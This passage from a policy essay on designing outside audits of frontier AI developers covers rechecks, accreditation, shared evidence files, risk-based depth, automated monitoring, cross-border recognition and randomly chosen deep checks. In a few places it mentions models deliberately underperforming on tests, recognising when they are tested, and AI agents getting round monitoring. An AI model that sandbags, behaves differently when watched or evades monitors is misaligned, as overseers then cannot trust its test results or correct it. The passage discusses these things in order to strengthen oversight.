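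A recheck limited to the log would still miss any copy not recorded in it. Gujarat's recheckers avoided some of this problem by going back to the chimney instead of relying on the auditor's notes. A good recheck in AI would similarly go back to the storage systems.

### Repeating an audit after the model has changed

A recheck is harder to interpret when what was audited has changed since the audit. In Gujarat the median recheck took place ten days after the original visit, and a factory could burn different fuel in the meantime. The pay formula dealt with this by averaging many readings, so that one odd result could not drastically cut an auditor's pay. A frontier developer can change its model or its safeguards overnight, and the new version may behave quite differently.

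| Original work | What the second team would need | What a different result would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Matching copying logs to approvals | The original logs and the storage systems' own records | Probably an error or a false statement |
| Testing a model | The same version, instructions, tools and filters, plus the auditor's prompts | A possible error, after allowing for chance |
| Red-team attack that succeeded | The attack and the version it defeated | The attack may have been unreliable, or the setup may differ |
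| Interview | Notes, and access to the same person | Perhaps only that the person remembers it differently |
| Judging whether a framework is adequate | The same evidence and written criteria | Possibly a reasonable disagreement |

The developer would have to keep old versions of its models for as long as a recheck might happen. Storage is cheap, but each retained copy also needs protection from theft. Illinois also permits bans on note-taking and copying, which could leave a second team with little to compare. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to record their procedures, evidence, criteria and reasoning in enough detail for another auditor to repeat the work. They also recommend fixing the questions and the criteria for success before the tests begin, so that auditors can't adjust them to suit the results.

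Chance can make two honest testers disagree. Suppose an auditor reports no harmful answers in 200 attempts, and a second team finds one in 200. If the true rate is one in 200, the auditor had a 37% chance of finding none, so there is no reason to suspect the auditor. If the second team finds four and the true rate is four in 200, that chance falls below 2%. This would justify a closer look, though the second team might have used a different setup.

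Test results can also depend on who the tester appears to be. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying the user's apparent identity. The differences were small on average, but models tended to answer people from AI laboratories more cautiously. Older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the user, but newer models' reasoning no longer does. A second team that logs in under another organisation's name could therefore get a different result even if neither team made a mistake.

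### An overseer and accreditation

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit AI counterpart to the PCAOB. It would write standards for governments to approve, and could fine auditors and withdraw their accreditation. One inspection method would be to have a separate auditor repeat an audit with equivalent access. Several governments could appoint board members, and many members would come from outside both AI and auditing, to make it harder for one government or industry to control the body. Until it exists, Brundage and colleagues want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public reviews of audit quality, including whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

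They also propose an accreditation programme. Auditors would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then add specialties such as biosecurity or information security. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would let academic researchers contribute while they train.

Accreditation can screen auditors for competence, but it can't make them report honestly. Gujarat's audit teams had to include people with degrees in environmental engineering, chemical engineering, chemistry and biology, yet under the old system they falsely reported 29% of their readings as legal. Accreditation is much more useful if somebody checks the auditors' work and can take their accreditation away.

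The overseer would need its own experts, but few people are qualified and they are in demand everywhere. In the Gujarat experiment, engineering colleges that never audited the factories rechecked the auditors' work. University researchers or a government institute could do similar work in AI, provided they did not recheck audits that relied on their own tests.

A threat to withdraw accreditation is also hard to believe when there are very few auditors. Scholl points out that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain. An overseer with four qualified AI auditors would face the same difficulty, since banning one would leave three to do all the work. It would be easier to withdraw an auditor's accreditation for a single specialty, or to bar the individual who led a bad audit. As long as developers can't choose the most lenient auditor, adding competent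 auditors would help too, because the overseer could ban one and still have enough to do the work.

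## How can a scheme get more assurance from the same burden?

Rechecking a tenth of an auditor's work can expose a false report and costs far less than a second audit. Developers also put much of their effort into preparing the same evidence again or supporting close examination of low-risk matters, so other parts of a scheme offer similar savings. Most ways of cutting that effort also make some faults easier to miss, so a good scheme uses part of the effort saved to look for them.

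### One evidence file, separate judgements

A developer that claims nobody can copy its model weights without permission might have to support that claim for a state auditor, a federal auditor, an adequacy assessor and a foreign regulator. With a shared file, it assembles the access lists, copying logs, approvals and red-team reports once. All four then work from the same file but reach their own conclusions.

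*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) describes such a file for assessments under EU rules. Each claim would point to a test report or process record in an agreed format, an index would match the evidence to the legal provisions it supports, and a log would record changes after release. The paper argues that this would shorten assessments and make assessors more consistent. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a registry in which every claim in a system card has its own identifier, linked to what the developer tested, under what conditions, and how it scored the results. Institutes in different countries could then tell whether they were checking the same claim.

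*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that developers will resist supplying the same information repeatedly or waiting through several evaluations that produce the same evidence. CAISI and AISI rely on voluntary access, so they have a reason to avoid straining developers' goodwill with duplicate requests.

Checkers who rely on the same file can all miss the same thing, such as a copy of the model in a customer's datacentre that the access list omits. Each checker therefore needs the right to ask for evidence outside the file, and at least one should gather its own evidence before reading the file.

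The file should also leave out earlier verdicts, because they can prime an auditor just as a colleague's answer can prime a nurse. An exception makes sense when a checker needs an earlier finding to answer a different question. For example, an adequacy assessor needs to know whether staff follow the rules.

One file won't suit every authority. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that regulators want different evidence and levels of assurance, and suggests modular templates that a developer can adapt to each jurisdiction. The developer should also keep the most sensitive parts of the file in a reading room on its premises.

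### A common core with specialists

Few organisations have all the skills that an audit of a frontier developer needs. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, compare six types of firm that could check whether a developer follows its safety framework. They rate the four largest accounting firms high on compliance reviews and handling secrets but low on AI expertise. They rate evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research high on AI expertise but low on compliance reviews. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, but they make a good case for having an accounting firm run the review and hire evaluators for the parts that need AI expertise.

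To check the weights claim, the accounting firm could match copying logs to approvals while a security specialist tests whether someone could alter the logs. The developer would explain its organisation once, to the lead auditor. Brundage and colleagues also want the lead auditor to see the results of conventional security assessments, so that nobody overlooks a weakness that falls between conventional and AI-specific security.

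Homewood and colleagues warn that such teams cost more to set up and can make it unclear who is responsible for what. Each specialist might assume that another had looked into the customer's datacentre. Requiring one lead auditor to sign for the whole audit would help, and Brundage and colleagues cite research showing that a signature requirement improved results in financial auditing. The lead auditor could still overlook something when instructing the specialists, so each specialist should have a few days to examine whatever they think is important.

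Government institutes could divide the work by subject. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* suggests that one institute might focus on models' internal workings and another on whether models help people acquire dangerous biological skills. This is more efficient than having every institute do a little of everything. But if only one institute tests for biological risk, nobody else is well placed to notice its mistakes, so a second institute should repeat a small sample of its tests.

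### Depth set by risk

A model far from any dangerous capability usually needs less scrutiny than one that is close. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the AI companies in this industry group approach outside assessment. Assessors can confirm the developer's own work, test the model by their own methods, or supply expertise the developer lacks. The Forum thinks targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far from a critical threshold, while a model near or past one might also need tests by independent methods.

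Assessors can confirm a result in several ways. Repeating the test may expose a mistake in the original set-up or show that the score depends heavily on the wording of the prompts. Reviewing the test's design may show, for example, that a quiz measures general knowledge of microbiology but is a poor measure of the ability to make a weapon. A design review can't reveal a bug that appears only when someone runs the test. Because repeats are expensive, assessors usually reserve them for results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold.

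Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards once a model completes half of a set of dangerous tasks. A short review might be enough for a model that scores 12%, while a score of 47% would justify a new test by an outside team.

However, the developer's own test determines how much outside scrutiny the model gets. If the test is poor, or the model deliberately underperforms, a dangerous model could score 12% and receive only the short review. An inexpensive screening test by an outsider would reduce this risk, as would occasional deep checks of models that appear safe.

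The Forum describes developers as deciding when and how deeply to involve outsiders, and says assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and widen the scope when they find something unexpected. Brundage and colleagues have the better argument, because nobody can know what information is necessary before knowing what the problem is.

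For checks on whether a developer follows its framework, Homewood and colleagues suggest three grades of review.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Large accounting firm | The same, plus an evaluation organisation | The same, plus specialists in several fields |
| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, signed statements | Also internal reports, approval emails and staff interviews | Also observation of work, system logs and the reviewer's own tests |
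| Method | Grade each promise as written | Test a short list of controls | Test a detailed list of controls |
| Public disclosure | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| Response to failures | No delay to any work | Delay some work until a few key areas comply | Delay some work until more key areas comply |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Yearly | Yearly |

A control is a specific practice that a reviewer can test. For example, a company might promise to keep its safety analysis accurate after a model's release. It could turn this promise into controls by naming two people to monitor the analysis, holding a meeting after each release and reviewing threats every quarter. The reviewer would then test a random selection.

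If a developer requires two people to approve every copy of the weights, a minimalist reviewer would learn who is responsible for that rule. A more ambitious reviewer could read approval emails and question engineers, and a comprehensive one could compare the approvals with the storage system's logs.

Homewood and colleagues think leading developers could manage either of the first two grades in their first review. The minimalist grade would give outsiders very little assurance, since the reviewer sees almost nothing of what staff do and the company can pick a convenient time for the review, but it might still be useful as a rehearsal. A company can save money without giving up evidence by appointing one person to deal with the reviewer, involving its lawyers early and fixing obvious problems through an internal review first.

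A deeper audit can be a better use of money than more light ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1 and $1 million or more at AAL-2. A developer could buy two or three AAL-1 audits for roughly the price of one at AAL-2, but they might all rely on the same signed statement from the head of security.

### Findings that lapse, and lighter reviews of small updates

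An auditor may correctly conclude in March that only people on the access list can open the weights, but a new datacentre could make that conclusion false in April. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and the way customers reach the model. If one of these changed significantly, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade until someone reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation company must apply to amend its certificate if its changes take it outside the requirements.

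Conditions save work when a change reopens only the findings that depend on what changed. The new datacentre would reopen the finding about access to the weights, but not the one about whether the model can help design a virus. Slow-changing matters such as governance could get a deep review once or twice a year, while releases and serious incidents would trigger their own reviews.

Deciding which changes are significant is harder. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on an equivalent for AI. If every change counts, the audit never ends, but outsiders rely on stale findings if too few do. The developer and the auditor could agree in advance on specific triggers, such as any new storage site or a rise of five percentage points in the model's success rate on a dangerous task.

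With triggers in place, small updates can get a lighter review. The EU's Code already allows companies to skip external testing of some models that are about as safe as an earlier one. Suppose a company updates its model 12 times a year and a full external test costs $1 million. Testing every update in full would cost $12 million. Fully testing two updates and giving the other ten a $100,000 review would cost $3 million.

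Small changes can add up, though. If four updates in a row each raised the success rate by four points, none would reach the five-point trigger, yet the total rise would be 16 points. Comparing each update with the last fully tested version solves this, because the second update would already be eight points above it. Developers also have a reason to call an update minor, so an outsider should check a random sample of those decisions.

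### Automated monitoring between audits

Software can check for the changes that make findings lapse. Every night, a program could compare the access list with the storage systems' records and alert the auditor to any copy at an unlisted site. Brundage and colleagues recommend such monitoring for things that change too fast for periodic review, such as a model's settings and behaviour. Most of the cost comes at the start, so daily checks need not cost much more than monthly ones.

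Monitoring a model in use also helps when the model recognises that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* warns that a developer can see how its model behaves in tests and in use, while a regulator may see only the tests.

A monitoring program covers only the systems that someone has connected to it, so it could easily miss the customer's datacentre too. It can also raise so many false alarms that staff stop taking them seriously. If it examines 10,000 events a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000, staff will get ten false alarms a day. A person or an AI agent might also get round it, as agents could have got round the monitoring that outsiders tested in OpenAI's summer pilot.

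An auditor can test the monitoring program by occasionally placing a harmless dummy file, labelled as model weights, where no copy should be. If no alert arrives, the monitoring has failed, even if the developer's dashboard shows no problem. Monitoring that passes such tests could replace some routine sampling of logs, but somebody still has to look for systems it doesn't cover.

### Recognising another country's evaluation

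Many governments will want confidence that a model has undergone appropriate safety tests before they allow companies to deploy it, as Singer and colleagues point out in *Trust but Verify*. If 20 governments each ran their own test and each test cost the developer $1 million, the developer would pay $20 million. Mutual recognition would let governments rely on one another's tests instead.

Other kinds of certification already have such a system. The national organisations that accredit certifiers and laboratories review one another's work under arrangements run by the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC). These reviews give authorities in one country grounds to trust a certificate from another. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) counts membership of these arrangements towards a country's capacity for cross-border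 cooperation on AI. Membership shows that a country knows how to accredit laboratories, but not that anyone has agreed how to test a frontier model.

Governments have endorsed mutual recognition of risk assessments but have made less progress on achieving it. The national AI institutes formed their network partly to promote it, according to *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026). In October 2026 the UK and Canada agreed to develop compatible security standards "to enable recognition" and to explore coordinated evaluations, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *UK-Canada Renewed AI Security Partnership*. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Canada, five other countries and ten companies signed a declaration in November. The signatories agreed to develop common technical standards, and the companies promised to permit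 some independent testing, but the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed.

The technical groundwork is thin. The institutes agreed in early 2026 on principles such as reproducibility and transparency but were still discussing what information to share, according to MLex's *Global AI safety institutes share consensus and questions on AI evaluations* (2026). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found no published joint exercise after the one in July 2025, in which the United States did not take part. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments tend to name the same kinds of check but diverge when stating thresholds. Tests of human uplift, meaning how much a model adds to what a person could already do, appear only twice in its sample.

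An authority should refuse to accept a foreign check in place of its own if any of the following is true:

- The check answered a different question. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, for instance, covers how a company manages AI. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that it does not show that a particular system complies with the EU AI Act.
- The developer offers a different version of the model in the second country, or uses weaker safeguards there.
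- The authority can't read the full report or have someone recheck a sample of the work.
- Nobody oversees the foreign checker, or the developer could choose the most lenient of several.
- The tests left out languages or uses that matter locally.
- The authority would lose the ability to run its own tests if it stopped doing them.

Britain's recent experience illustrates the last condition. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that in October the UK's AI minister said AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. If Britain had disbanded its testing teams because it could use American results, it would have had little to offer when access became possible again.

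But refusing to look at foreign results would have been worse. AISI said in September that no organisation outside the US had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, so American tests were probably the best independent evidence then available to British officials. An authority can use a foreign test as evidence without treating it as a substitute for its own.

A useful compromise is for a regulator to accept another body's measurements but make its own judgement about them. If CAISI found that a model completed 30% of a set of hacking tasks, the European Commission could accept that figure and decide for itself whether 30% was too high. Medical device regulators do something similar when they share an audit report but decide separately which products to allow.

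Officials can compare such figures only if testers measure in the same way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* proposes that AI companies pay for shared testing tools, while only neutral funders pay for defining "safe". This separation is sensible, but a bug in a shared tool can affect every evaluator, so each institute should keep a few tests of its own.

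### Random deep checks

A developer that knows when an audit will happen and what it will cover can behave well just for the audit, which Homewood and colleagues call "review-time behavior". Randomly choosing what to audit makes this harder and lets a few deep checks deter misconduct in many areas.

Suppose a developer could gain *G* by taking a deliberate shortcut, such as skipping tests that its framework requires so that it can release a model sooner. Let *a* be the chance that an auditor examines that area, *d* the chance that the examination finds the shortcut, and *L* the penalty. The developer's expected penalty is *adL*. If it keeps the gain even when caught, the shortcut doesn't pay as long as *adL* is at least *G*, or

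*a* ≥ *G* / (*dL*)

Suppose a developer would gain $20 million by cheating, an audit would detect the cheating 70% of the time, and the penalty is $200 million. For the expected penalty to at least match the gain, the chance of an audit must be at least 20 / (0.7 × 200), or one in seven. If the developer's safety work falls into seven areas and a deep check of each costs $1 million, checking all seven would cost $7 million a year. Checking one area chosen at random each year would cost $1 million and still give every area that one-in-seven chance.

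If the penalty is $3 million, the most Illinois can seek for a repeat violation, the formula gives an audit probability of about 9.5. A probability can't exceed 1, so no frequency of audits is enough. Even a developer certain to be audited would expect to pay only $2.1 million for a $20 million gain. Making it give back the gain when caught would not be enough either, because it would still have a 30% chance of keeping the $20 million.

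Larger penalties are possible. The federal bill's fines of up to $1 million a day could reach $200 million if a violation lasted 200 days and officials sought the maximum. Delaying a release, as Homewood and colleagues suggest for serious failures, could also cost a developer far more than a small fine. In the earlier example, a 28-day delay cost up to $31 million in sales. Adding a $3 million fine would bring the penalty to as much as $34 million and lower the necessary chance of an audit to 84%.

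The area examined last time has to stay in the draw, or the developer could safely cut corners there the next year. Someone other than the developer should run the draw. The auditor should be able to examine records from the whole year, so that the developer can't just tidy up after the draw.

The formula depends on the detection rate, which nobody knows for a real audit. If it were 35% instead of 70%, the required chance of an audit would double to two in seven. The formula also leaves out some of how companies behave. A manager might take the shortcut to earn a bonus and leave before the company pays the penalty. Extra random inspections barely improved compliance in Gujarat, where the regulator seldom closed factories that were only slightly over the limit.

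Deterrence works only on faults that the developer knows about. If everyone has forgotten the copy in the customer's datacentre, nobody is weighing the risk of a penalty. The random check might find it, but with a one-in-seven chance of an examination each year and a 70% chance that an examination detects the copy, the overall chance is only 10% a year. Finding unknown faults takes new evidence and different methods.

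### The imagined developer's checks, redesigned

The imagined developer with $4 billion in revenue faced five main outside checks in 2028: the Illinois audit, the federal audit, the adequacy assessment, the external evaluation under the EU's Code, and the tests by CAISI and AISI, counted here as one. At the invented prices used earlier, preparing for each check separately and taking part in all five costs $15 million. With one shared file, the cost falls to $8 million.

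On its own, the shared file benefits the developer. Staff who assemble the same evidence twice sometimes notice an omission, so suppose 15% of serious faults escape all five checks when the developer prepares for each one separately, and 20% escape when it uses a shared file. If there is a 5% chance of a fault that would cost the developer $1 billion, the extra five percentage points add $2.5 million to its expected losses, much less than the $7 million it saves. But if the fault would also do $9 billion of damage to other people, the total expected loss rises by $25 million. A regulator should therefore not let the developer keep the whole saving.

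The redesigned scheme spends half of it.

| Part of the scheme | What changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence file | The developer prepares once and records every later change | $3 million |
| Illinois and federal audits | One firm does the fieldwork and writes two reports | $2 million |
| Adequacy assessment | The assessor uses the auditor's compliance findings and judges whether the framework is strong enough | $1 million |
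| EU evaluation, and tests by CAISI and AISI | The testers divide the subjects and share measurements | $2 million |
| Independent team | It gathers its own evidence, and examines one area drawn by lot in depth | $3 million |
| Re-examination | Another team rechecks a random tenth of the work in all five checks | $0.5 million |
| Total | | $11.5 million |

The audits would probably cost less than $2 million if one firm did both, but the total doesn't count on that.

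The independent team would look for what the shared file leaves out. To check the weights claim, it would make its own list of every copy of the weights from datacentre bills, customer contracts and the storage systems' records. It would open the file only after finishing this list, and then compare its list with the one in the file. A regulator would choose the team, which would decide which staff to interview.

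If the team found half of the faults that the other checks miss, the share of faults missed by the whole scheme would fall from 20% to 10%. The scheme would then miss fewer faults than the original five checks and cost $3.5 million less. To match the original 15%, the team would have to find a quarter of what the other checks miss. If it found less than that, the developer would still save money, but the scheme would miss more faults than the original. Planting a few faults each year, such as a dummy copy of the weights at an unlisted site, would help show what share the team finds.

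Some of the remaining $3.5 million could pay for automated monitoring, especially for a developer that changes its models often. A smaller developer might do without the monitoring and have the independent team visit every second year. But it should keep some independent collection of evidence, because its auditors would rely on the same file.

For the redesign to work, the federal bill would have to let the verification organisation rely on the compliance auditor's findings, and regulators would have to allow for the independent team. But a developer could start the shared file before these rules change, and its auditors could agree to keep their verdicts out of it.
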